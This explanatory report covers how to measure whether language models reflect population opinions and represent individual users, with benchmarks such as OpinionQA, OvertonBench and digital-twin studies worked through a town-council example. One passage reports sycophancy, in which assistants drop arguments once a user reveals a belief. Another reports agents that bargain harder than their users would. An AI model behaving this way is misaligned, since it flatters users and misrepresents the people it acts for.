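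Raters of the same response gave different ratings about 85% of the time. Men rated responses as less toxic and less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated them as more sensitive and emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them higher on both than White participants did. Participants aged 51 to 60 found them less helpful than those under 31 did.

The paper describes men's toxicity ratings as 18% lower, but the figure refers to odds. If 30% of women called a response toxic, 18% lower odds would mean about 26% of men did. The 44% difference between Black and White participants on emotional awareness is also a difference in the odds of a higher rating. The abstract gives the conservatives' figure for emotional awareness as 27.9%, but in the detailed results that figure is for sensitivity, and the one for emotional awareness is 27%.

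The researchers then tuned seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation for most of the tests. They had GPT-4o-mini score the tuned models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness, both from 0 to 1. Models tuned on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black participants'. Tuning on a group's ratings of one quality had no clear effect on the other.

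These differences do not show that one group's feedback makes a better model. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses for emotional awareness, so a model tuned on Black participants' judgments could score lower because GPT-4o-mini's scores match White participants' judgments more closely. The group data were also small. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality, and people within every group disagreed a great deal.

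The form of the data had a larger effect. The table shows how much tuning changed the toxicity score, compared with no tuning.

| Ratings used for tuning | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each response | −0.158 |
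| One rater's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22% more than the two-point scale, which the researchers created by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones. The two-point version therefore also had less data, and people might answer differently if a form offered them only two choices.

Keeping every rating worked 53% better than using the majority's rating, and Ali and colleagues attribute this to the information in disagreement. Part of the advantage may come from having more examples, since each response had about three raters on average. A shortage of examples probably also explains why using only unanimous ratings did worst, since raters agreed on only about 15% of the responses. But averaging, which also leaves one rating per response, did almost as well as keeping them all. An average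 preserves some of the strength of people's judgments but hides who disagreed. The result is therefore better evidence against majority voting than for keeping each person's rating separate.

The last test compared methods of training on toxicity and emotional awareness together. Direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group relative policy optimisation, which has the model write several answers and reinforces those that score above the set's average, reduced toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. ("Group" here means a set of answers, not of people.) Training on toxicity alone reduced it by 0.243, so adding the second goal made the reduction smaller. These results cover one dataset and one way of turning ratings into rewards, which is too narrow a basis for ranking the two methods in general.

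Several features of the study limit how far its findings apply to personalised agents. Answers to provocative questions about gender may divide people differently from advice on street closures or pensions. The models were small and mostly "uncensored", with little or no safety training, so they had more toxicity to remove than a commercial assistant would. Two people checked the automated scoring on only 50 responses, and agreement averaged 85%. Only 46 participants were over 60, and few were conservative.

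Nearly all the raters would want lower toxicity, so a model can become less toxic without representing a minority's views any better. To test whether keeping disagreement in the data improves representation, the researchers could ask new participants from each group to judge the tuned models' answers. They could then check whether people whose views lose under majority voting are more satisfied when training keeps the dissenting ratings.

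## Measuring whether a model reflects a population

Suppose a vendor offers the council a language model that "reflects the town", so that the council can try out its consultation form before sending it out. The council can check the vendor's claim by asking residents and the model the same questions and comparing the answers. The result depends on which questions it asks, how it gets the model's answers, and what it counts as a difference.

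### From questions to a score

The council needs some questions that divide the age groups, such as the street closure, and some that do not. If 90% of both groups want the pavement repaired, a model that estimates 95% for one group and 60% for the other predicts a disagreement that doesn't exist. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including such questions to tell faithful answers from stereotypes. New questions are also better than old ones, because a model's training data may include the published results of an old survey.

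The council then surveys a random sample of residents and calculates the share who chose each answer. It asks the model the same questions, with the same wording and options, once for residents in general and once for each age group. A distance measure turns each pair of distributions, the model's and the residents', into a number, which is 0 if the two are identical.

The council also has to decide how to combine these numbers. Averaging over residents gives the younger group 60% of the weight, while averaging over groups gives each group half. Reporting only the worst group's result shows the most serious failure. The choice depends on the claim being checked. For example, if the vendor says that older residents can rely on the model, the council needs the figure for older residents on its own.

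Finally, the council has to allow for chance, which makes even a perfect model look slightly wrong. Suppose the model correctly puts support among older residents at 30%, and the council surveys 80 of them. The survey will typically miss the true figure by about 4 points, so the model will seem to be off by the same amount. Asking more questions does not remove this error, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel out. The council can estimate roughly how large a distance chance alone can produce by splitting the human sample in half at random and measuring the distance between the halves.

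### Three ways to obtain a model's answer

A survey respondent answers by ticking a box, but at least three things could count as a model's answer. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating them as interchangeable.

One measure uses **option probabilities**. A language model gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next, so if the form labels "yes" as A and "no" as B, the council can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" after the question. This takes a single request, but the model might have started its answer with something else. Suppose "A" has a probability of 3%, "B" 1%, and other openings the remaining 96%. Rescaling the two option probabilities to total 100% gives 75% support, but that figure uses only 4% of the model's probability. The method also works poorly for models that reason at length, since they choose an option only after writing a lot of other text.

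**Sampled answers** come from asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. This records what the model would write, but each answer's share depends on the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. If a model answers "no" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, and its answer is a single word, it will answer "no" 84% of the time at 0.5 and every time at 0. Sampling also adds error, about 4 percentage points either way for 500 replies when the true share is 30%.

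**Stated percentages** come from prompting the model for the share of older residents who would support the closure. A model could give 30% and still answer "no" almost every time it plays an older resident. The two are compatible because 30% is a forecast for 400 people and "no" is the most likely answer from any one of them. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) cites a study by Nicole Meister and colleagues, which found that models are generally more accurate when they state a population's distribution than when they reproduce it through sampled answers.

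A council that wants a forecast should therefore probably ask the model for percentages. But accurate percentages are not evidence of how simulated residents, or agents acting for real ones, would fill in the form. The developer can only find that out by having the model fill in the form many times and counting the results.

### Three distances

For two distributions P and Q over the same answers, **total variation** is half the sum of the differences between their shares:

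TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the population's. For a yes-or-no question, it is the gap between the two percentages of yes answers.

**Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares each distribution with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y P(y) log₂(P(y)/M(y)) + ½ Σ_y Q(y) log₂(Q(y)/M(y))

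With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1. It increases sharply when one distribution leaves out an answer that the other includes. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which makes the same result look larger. A divergence of 0.03 is a distance of 0.17, so a report has to specify which it uses.

**Earth mover's distance**, also called Wasserstein distance, takes account of the order of the answers. For K answers in order, with F(k) as the share who chose one of the first k, the version scaled to run from 0 to 1 is

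EMD(P, Q) = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

where k runs from 1 to K − 1. Moving 10% of people from "strongly oppose" to "oppose" costs less than moving them to "strongly support".

These measures can rank the same models differently. Suppose the form offers three options, and the 60 older residents who want exemptions for disabled drivers choose the middle one. One model leaves out that option, and another overstates support for a full closure.

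| | Close the street | Close with exemptions | Keep it open | TV | JS | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 54% | 6% | 40% | – | – | – |
| Model that omits exemptions | 54% | 0% | 46% | 0.06 | 0.032 | 0.03 |
| Model that overstates support | 60% | 6% | 34% | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.06 |

The models are equally good by total variation. The model that omits exemptions is about eleven times worse by Jensen–Shannon divergence. However, it is twice as good by earth mover's distance, because "keep it open" is only one step from "close with exemptions".

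Total variation suits unordered answers, such as which party someone supports, and is the easiest measure to explain to a council. Earth mover's distance suits ratings and other ordered scales. Jensen–Shannon divergence is useful when omitting a minority's answer matters most, but it ignores order and has no simple unit. With any of these measures, it is worth listing separately the answers that people gave but the model never did. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a small total variation can hide such an omission, as it does for all 60 residents in this example.

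### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Two datasets from 2023 made it common to compare models' survey answers with people's. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from multiple-choice questions in American opinion surveys and used it to compare models with US demographic groups. Esin Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA to extend the comparison to different countries.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of these studies. Models matched some groups better than others, with gaps by education, religion and social class, and their answers were closer to Western opinion. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models more closely matched people who resembled the company's annotators. The models' answers also varied less than those of real people.

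Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the questions. In 2026, Demographic Pluralism reached a distance of 0.276 on GlobalOpinionQA, which is still a considerable error. This figure averages separate comparisons for each country and question, so it does not measure whether the model's answers differ between countries as much as people's real answers do, or whether opinions that are correlated in reality are also correlated in the model.

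### Flattening and caricature

A model that predicts 54% support in both age groups matches the town's overall figure exactly. So does a model that predicts 90% among younger residents and 0% among older ones, since 90% of 600 is 540. The real figures are 70% and 30%. The first model is wrong by 16 points for younger residents and 24 for older ones, and it flattens the groups by removing a real difference of 40 points. The second is wrong by 20 and 30 points, and it caricatures the groups by widening the difference to 90 points.

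Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, turn flattening and caricature into a single number. They first calculate cultural divergence (CD), the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country's answers and the plain average of all the countries' answers. They then divide the model's figure by the human one:

CDP = CD_model / CD_human

A CDP below 100% indicates flattening, and one above 100% indicates caricature. The same calculation works for the town's two age groups. Their plain average is 50% support, and each group's divergence from it is 0.030.

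| | Support under 60 | Support among older residents | Overall support | Group errors (points) | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 70% | 30% | 54% | – | 100% |
| Flattening | 54% | 54% | 54% | 16 and 24 | 0% |
| Caricature | 90% | 0% | 54% | 20 and 30 | about 745% |
| Reversed groups | 30% | 70% | 46% | 40 and 40 | 100% |

The last row shows a serious limitation of CDP, which Chae and colleagues acknowledge. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still has a perfect CDP, because CDP measures how far apart the groups are but not which group is on which side. CDP is therefore only meaningful alongside the errors for each group.

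A model that shows too little variety within groups can also exaggerate the difference between them. If it answers "yes" for every younger resident and "no" for every older one, its CDP rises to about 1,030%.

Chae and colleagues tested four open-weight models on six questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's values, and on a 50-item personality questionnaire. They used the survey questions for six countries and the questionnaire for three. For each country they simulated 300 people with each of three kinds of prompt. The simplest described the model as an average human being from that country. The second contained a character profile expanded from a one-line persona, and the most detailed listed attributes such as education, religion, political leaning and hobbies. The table gives the World Values Survey results for the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B.

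| Prompt | Divergence from real answers | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| Average person from the country | 0.247 | 439% |
| Short persona expanded into a profile | 0.123 | 61% |
| Detailed list of attributes | 0.085 | 27% |

The detailed prompt matched each country's answers best but lost most of the differences between countries. This pattern was typical of the eight combinations of model and questionnaire. The detailed prompt had the lowest divergence from real answers in six and the strongest flattening in all eight, with a CDP between 14% and 59%. The simplest prompt produced caricature in all eight, with a CDP between 184% and 501%. This may be because 300 copies of one "average" person agree with each other too much, which would exaggerate the differences between countries as the all-or-nothing answers did in the town.

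These percentages look more extreme than the underlying changes, because Jensen–Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of a difference. When the researchers moved every country's real answers 20% of the way towards the average, CDP fell to 62%. A CDP of 27% therefore means differences have shrunk to roughly half their real size.

The usual distance can miss flattening because countries differ much less from each other than models differ from people. On the World Values Survey questions, replacing every country's real answers with the six-country average would erase all national differences but produce a divergence of only 0.022, about a tenth of the models' median of 0.235. A developer who picked a system by its average distance alone could easily choose one that treats Kenyans and Germans as interchangeable.

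The study is weaker evidence that detailed personas cause flattening in general. The researchers drew attributes from one fixed list regardless of country, so a simulated Kenyan was as likely as a simulated German to have any given religion or political leaning. Much of the flattening may come from that design. A council could avoid this by building its simulated residents from the real mix of ages, incomes and car ownership in each group. The study also used only English prompts, and three of its four models had 13 billion parameters or fewer.

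### Whether opinions go together

A model can give the right share of support for every question in every group and still be wrong about how many people hold two opinions at once. Suppose 54% of residents support the street closure and 54% want a new bus route. If the same residents support each, 54% want both. If the two opinions are unrelated, about 29% do, and if they overlap as little as possible, only 8% do. A model with two correct percentages could therefore mislead a council that wants to propose the closure and the bus route together.

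Williams and colleagues tested whether models reproduce such links, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, US Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. They tested Phi-3 Mini without any group information, with demographic prompting (which they call persona prompting), and with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions came from OpinionGPT, an existing set of add-ons for Phi-3 Mini, each trained on posts by members of one group in Reddit forums where people answer questions about their group. The researchers sampled 500 answers to each question from each of the 21 versions, about two million in all.

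The researchers first compared the model's answers with real people's one question at a time, using earth mover's distance for ordered answers and total variation for the rest. Fine-tuning brought the model's answers closer to people's for all ten groups, and persona prompting did so for all but liberals. Fine-tuning gave the larger improvement for eight of the ten.

Even without group information, the model's answers were less varied than people's. Persona prompting made them less varied still, often reducing them to a single response, whereas fine-tuning made them more varied, often more than the real group's, and so overstated disagreement. For the political groups, however, every version gave less varied answers than real liberals and conservatives did.

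To measure links between questions, the researchers calculated each group's average answer to each question, leaving out 18 questions whose answers have no order. For every pair of the remaining 175 questions, they measured how strongly the averages rose and fell together across the ten groups. For example, if groups that value respect for authority more also tend to value family more, those two questions have a positive correlation. This gives 15,225 correlations for people and the same number for each method.

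The table compares the human and simulated sets. "Pattern match" is the correlation between them, where 1 means the same pairs of questions go together. "Typical error" is the root mean square difference between them, so lower is better. The researchers also repeated the comparison after grouping the questions into 12 topics.

| | Pattern match, questions | Typical error, questions | Pattern match, topics | Typical error, topics |
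|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers with the links shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Neither method came close to the human pattern. The two halves of the human sample agreed almost perfectly, so noise in the survey cannot explain the failure. Prompting reproduced the pattern slightly better than fine-tuning, although its typical error on individual questions was larger. For topics, prompting did better on both measures, and fine-tuning lost the pattern altogether. Williams and colleagues suggest that separately trained add-ons may diverge, whereas persona prompts all use one shared model, but they did not test this explanation.

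The results show that a method that matches the population better on single questions can be worse at preserving the links between answers, so a developer has to test for both. They concern one small model from 2024, with English prompts and training data from Reddit, whose users are younger than the population, and do not show that current models fail in the same way.

The study's correlations also describe groups rather than individuals. Groups with more support for street closures might also have more support for new bus routes, even if different people within them support each. The researchers sampled every answer independently, so no simulated person answered more than one question. They propose having the model answer a whole survey in sequence, with each answer depending on the earlier ones. The council would need a method like this to find out how many residents want both the closure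 and the bus route.

### Covering the reasonable views

Overton pluralism requires an assistant to explain the whole debate, so matching percentages is the wrong test for it. Wu and Bodhwani measure it with two fractions. Coverage is the share of supported views that the response includes, and validity is the share of views in the response that people support.

Suppose residents support three positions: closing the street, keeping it open, and closing it with exemptions. An assistant presents the first two and adds a toll and a night-time closure, which no resident supports. Its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 2/4. If it listed twenty positions that included all three real ones, coverage would rise to 3/3 but validity would fall to 3/20. A test that measured only coverage would score the longer list higher.

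Counting views requires a rule for deciding when two sentences express the same one. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, match generated views to reference views by similarity of meaning. The simplest rule would let several paraphrases match the same reference view, so their method accepts a pair only if each view is the other's best match, then removes both and repeats the search. It also hides words that come from the question, because they make unrelated sentences look alike.

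Fu and colleagues used this score to train small models to present more views. After training, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 46.7 on an automatic coverage test, compared with 27.2 for the untrained version when asked for several perspectives. Training can therefore make a small model cover more of a given list of views. However, a language model wrote the reference views and people then reviewed them, so the list may omit views that real people hold.

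**OvertonBench**, from *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), takes its list of views from 1,208 Americans matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three of 60 contested questions. They wrote down their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' responses represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A response counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held it gave an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented").

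For example, a question about gun control produced six viewpoints. A response that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. The weighted score counts people instead of viewpoints, so if 61% of participants held one of the two viewpoints and 5% held the other, it would be 0.66.

The eight models averaged 0.39, and 0.48 on the weighted score. DeepSeek V3 did best overall. Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the models covered it raised the score to only 0.69. A response that satisfied just the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.52, higher than every model except DeepSeek V3. The models therefore often failed to satisfy even the most common viewpoint.

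These scores are less precise than they look, because each question had about 60 participants. A viewpoint held by 5% of them is represented by about three people's ratings. The benchmark also has no direct measure of validity, and all eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

The definition of "covered" also makes a large difference. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapted the OvertonBench score to medical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. It counted a value as covered if the model's explanation mentioned it at all, and average coverage was 0.86. The two figures are not directly comparable because the questions and models differ, but mentioning a consideration is much easier than making the people who care about it feel represented. If an assistant wrote "some residents have concerns about access", that would count as coverage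 under the easier test but would probably leave the drivers who need exemptions dissatisfied.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with political neutrality. Models whose responses people had judged more slanted tended to cover more viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and the neutrality score. With only seven models, compared on 15 questions, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. Coverage and neutrality are still different properties, because a bland response can seem neutral while representing nobody's view.

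Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. Given a person's written view and some of their other ratings, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the person's average rating of the other seven responses as the prediction had an average error of 0.70, so the model added little. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated benchmarks, but each test replaced the ratings of only one model and kept human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh to first. Some reordering is normal because the human scores were close together, but the automated benchmark is not yet a safe way to choose between similar models.

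**PluralEval** (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*) uses existing discussions instead of a new survey. It breaks comments into small, separate claims and checks how many of these a model's response covers. This captures arguments that a multiple-choice form would miss, such as one about the distance from the bus stop to the shops. But the reference population is people who chose to join a discussion, so a claim's presence does not show how many residents would agree with it.

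Coverage fell systematically when the user revealed a belief, which is the most important result for personalised agents. Mundada and colleagues call this drop a collapse of pluralism through sycophancy. If the retired woman mentions that she supports the closure, her assistant may leave out arguments it would otherwise have given. A developer can test for this by asking the same question with and without her opinion and comparing the coverage.

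Yang and colleagues measure coverage without a list of views. They convert each text into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and count a person's text as covered if one of the model's lies near it. They tested five open models on two creativity tasks and on Harry Potter fan fiction. The models covered between 35% and 47% of people's texts on average, while an equally large sample from other people covered about 89%. Yet 94–98% of the models' texts lay close to something a person had written. The models' texts were concentrated near the centre of the human range and missed unusual responses.

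On one of the creativity tasks, finding new uses for everyday objects, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 increased coverage from 21% to 50%. It also reduced validity, the share of texts within the human range, from 97% to 92%. The method is better suited to stories than to political opinions, because opposite opinions can be expressed in very similar words, such as "the street should close" and "the street should not close".

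### The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which ran the public constitution exercise with Anthropic, wants to make tests of representativeness routine. CIP's *Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a benchmark based on Global Dialogues, its surveys of thousands of people worldwide about the future of AI.

In each test, a model receives a demographic profile and the group's real answers to some questions, then predicts the distribution of answers to another. In CIP's example, the prompt describes young urban women in the United States, 70% of whom find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable and 40% of whom are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model has to predict what percentage of the group chose each answer to a question about bonds with AI chatbots, and the test compares its prediction with the real answers.

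CIP wants to measure how accurate a model's predictions are, whether they improve when the model receives more information about a group, and whether they are equally good for different populations. The second measure is a useful addition to OpinionQA-style tests. The council could give a model older residents' votes on a bus lane and a new car park, then check whether its estimate for the street closure moved towards 30%. If the estimate stayed the same, the model would be relying on its existing assumptions about older people.

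The announcement describes a pilot and a planned public leaderboard but contains no scores. A model that has just read a group's answers about pets and fictional characters might score well by copying the closest one. Models should therefore have to beat that simple rule, as well as a prediction that every group will answer like the whole sample. Profiles that combine region, age, religion and type of area will also leave few people in some groups, and the resulting margins of error could hide most differences between models.

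The framework has the model state percentages, so a high score would be good evidence that a council could use the model to forecast how a group will respond. CIP also suggests that the benchmark could help users trust a model as a proxy for their own interests. The test cannot establish that a model deserves this trust, because it scores predictions about groups rather than individuals.

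## Measuring whether an agent represents the person it acts for

A model could perfectly predict how much support a street closure has among older residents and still give the wrong answers when it fills in a form about the closure for one of them, a retired woman with asthma. To check whether her assistant represents her, a tester needs her own answers before she sees the assistant's, because people may accept a plausible draft that they would never have written. She and the assistant fill in the form separately, without seeing each other's answers, and the tester compares the two. One comparison is weak evidence, so the tester repeats this over many decisions.

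### Same words, same choices, same outcome

The tester also has to decide what should match.

| Standard | What the tester compares | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | The comment she would write and the one the assistant writes | A small change in wording that reverses the meaning |
| Same choices | Her vote, ranking or offer and the assistant's | The reasons and conditions behind the choice |
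| Same outcome | The group's decision with her taking part and with the assistant in her place | An error too small to change the group's decision |

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, by Daniel Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues for the third standard. In their account, a mechanism such as a voting rule or a mediator turns what the participants say or choose into an outcome. Each participant gets a payoff, which is how good that outcome is by their own preferences. An agent represents a person well if everyone in the group can expect the same payoffs with the agent taking part as with the person. The gap between the two is

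D = max over τ and g of L(E[g(ω) | π*, τ], E[g(ω) | π̃, τ])

Here π* is how the people would behave, π̃ is how the same group would behave with one or more agents in people's places, τ is the mechanism and ω is the outcome. The function g lists everyone's payoffs, and L measures the difference between the two lists. A perfect representative has a gap of 0. Because the formula takes a maximum, the gap reflects the agent's worst result across all the mechanisms and payoffs the tester considers.

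A more obvious test would require the agent to produce every utterance with the same probability as the person. Jarrett and colleagues consider this too strict, because much of what people say makes no difference to the result. If the woman would write "fumes set off my asthma" and her assistant writes "exhaust makes my asthma worse", the council will treat the two comments alike. Comparing only the content would be enough, but it can seldom be separated cleanly from style.

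They also consider the test too weak, because a discussion or negotiation has several steps and small mismatches add up. If an assistant has a 95% chance at each turn of doing what its user would have done, it has only about a 60% chance of doing so for ten turns in a row. Jarrett and colleagues prove that an exact copy of someone's behaviour always produces the same payoffs, so this objection applies only to approximate copies, but every real agent is approximate.

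The outcome standard has its own weakness in large groups. If everyone else votes in person and the woman's assistant wrongly votes "no", the closure passes by 539 to 461 instead of 540 to 460, and nobody's payoff changes. A tester who considered only this vote would give a perfect score to an assistant that always voted against her. The definition prevents this only if the tester includes mechanisms in which her vote can change the outcome, such as a committee of three or a rule that draws one ballot at random. For a single user, it is therefore safer to report the assistant's choices as well as the outcomes.

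### Agents in a search for consensus

Jarrett and colleagues tested their definition on records of 1,662 discussions among people in the United Kingdom. In each discussion, three to five participants wrote opinions on a political question, and an AI mediator drafted a statement they might all accept. The participants critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critique in a participant's place. Each model received the question, the participant's opinion on it, the draft, and what the participant had written about other questions. The researchers tested the models on 462 people whose writing was not in the training data.

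One participant accepted the idea of a wealth tax but warned that too severe a tax would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model's response made the same point in different words. The response from the untrained version of that model questioned whether the tax should exist, which the participant had accepted. The smaller trained model's response only agreed with the draft. This didn't contradict the participant, but it could also have changed the outcome because it left out the warning.

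The researchers had the mediator revise the drafts using the real critiques, and again using the agents' critiques. A separate model then predicted how much each participant would agree with the results. Compared with the real critiques, those from untrained agents lowered predicted agreement significantly, while those from trained agents lowered it little or not at all.

However, when an agent replaced only one person in a group, good and bad agents led to similar statements. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that the mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques. The street vote has the same weakness, since we can't tell whether an agent got someone's contribution right if the mechanism ignores that contribution. The differences between agents became much clearer when agents replaced the whole group.

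The experiment's results are encouraging, but the task was fairly easy because every participant had already written an opinion on the question and the agents only had to apply it to a draft. A model estimated the participants' agreement with the final statements, which the participants did not judge themselves. Jarrett and colleagues intend such agents for simulations and do not advocate using them as substitutes for people who are accountable for a decision.

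### Simulating 1,052 people

Most other studies compare choices. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. A language model read each person's interview and predicted their responses.

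Two weeks later, the participants did everything except the interview again. People do not always repeat their own answers, so the researchers compared each agent's accuracy with its participant's consistency:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the agent matched / share of answers the person repeated

Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) reports the best-known result from the first version of the study, a normalised accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. The agents matched people's answers 85% as often as the people matched their own when asked again, which is different from matching 85% of their answers.

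The current version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports the raw figures. The table's second column gives each raw figure divided by people's own consistency. The third shows how much of the gap each method closes between giving everyone the most common answers and matching people as well as they match themselves.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency | Distance covered |
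|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Normalised figures look impressive partly because a rule that ignores all differences between people already scores 75%. The interviews still helped a great deal, but demographics hardly helped at all. In an exploratory test, a random fifth of the interview was enough for 67.1% accuracy, so a useful agent may not require a two-hour interview with its user.

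An agent's accuracy can also exceed the person's own consistency. Suppose someone would answer "yes" to a question 80% of the time. Two of their answers would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but an agent that always answered "yes" would match them 80% of the time. Its normalised accuracy would be 118%, even though it would never answer "no", as the person does 20% of the time.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, criticised the first version because outsiders could not get the data or judge how far the interviews had covered the test questions. Park and colleagues have since checked 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something in the interview. They share the survey responses, but not the interviews, with academic researchers. Independent tests are more important because three of them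 have founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

Peng and colleagues tested digital twins in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The twins drew on long records of people's earlier answers, but the correlation between people's responses and their twins' averaged only about 0.20. The twins' responses were also closer to those of the same model without any personal data than to those of the people they represented (average gaps of 0.175 and 0.252, on a scale from 0 to 1). Results were broadly similar with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

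Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with a generic model on their own data. Agents given only demographics agreed with the generic model on 75% of answers and with the person on 61%. Agents given interviews and survey answers were closer to the person, agreeing with the person on 73% of answers and with the generic model on 64%.

A likely reason for the different results is that the General Social Survey's questions were closer to the information the agents had. The survey covers politics, religion and family, which the interviews also covered. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, which were often far from the stored answers. The woman's assistant is therefore likely to be more reliable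 on matters she has already discussed with it.

Neither study supports letting an agent negotiate without limits. The economic games tested how people share money, trust a stranger or contribute to a common fund, and the interviews did not improve predictions of these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and survey answers and 0.27 with demographics. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The agents also favoured the most profitable choices more than people did. An agent like this might drive a harder bargain with a neighbour than its user would want.

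An agent that speaks for someone needs another kind of test. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the interview study compared recorded answers, but did not follow the participants for longer or have friends or relatives judge a conversation with the agent.

### When errors lean one way

Suppose every resident delegates the street vote to an assistant, and the assistants are right for 80% of supporters and 95% of opponents.

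| Residents' own view | Assistant votes "yes" | Assistant votes "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the closure | 432 | 108 | 540 |
| Oppose the closure | 23 | 437 | 460 |
| All residents | 455 | 545 | 1,000 |

The assistants are right for 869 residents, or 87%. Yet recorded support falls from 54% to 45.5%, and the closure fails.

With true support s, accuracy a for supporters and accuracy b for opponents, the expected recorded support is

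s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

If the assistants had been right for 87% of each group, recorded support would have been about 53% and the closure would probably have passed. Equal error rates pull a result towards 50% but don't change the expected majority, as long as the assistants are right more than half the time. Unequal rates can reverse the majority, and they could easily arise if assistants voted "no" whenever they knew too little about their users.

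A council can detect the problem by asking a random sample of residents how they would have voted and calculating a and b separately. It can then estimate the true level of support:

(0.455 − 0.05) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.54

With a small sample, a and b would be uncertain, and so would the corrected total. The correction also leaves 131 residents with the wrong vote cast in their names.

Agents are worse at reproducing a voter's choices when the ballot has more options. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026) used surveys of real voters to create more than 50,000 AI voters and simulate 363 elections. Some were US presidential elections, and others came from a 2023 campaign in Aarau, Switzerland, in which residents decided how to spend part of the city's budget. The study measured how often an AI voter's ballot put one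 option ahead of another when the real voter's ballot did too.

Agreement between voters and their agents averaged 84.5% in the US elections, where the prompts included voters' ideology and party. It fell to 28% in a survey with five invented projects and to 5.7% in the real Aarau vote, which had 33 projects. If a voter and an agent each picked three of 33 projects at random, they would agree on about 9% of preferences, so the AI ballots in Aarau were probably no better than chance. The models ranged from GPT-3 to DeepSeek R1 and are now old, so newer ones may do better. But an agent's record on yes-or-no votes is a poor guide to how it would vote on a longer ballot.

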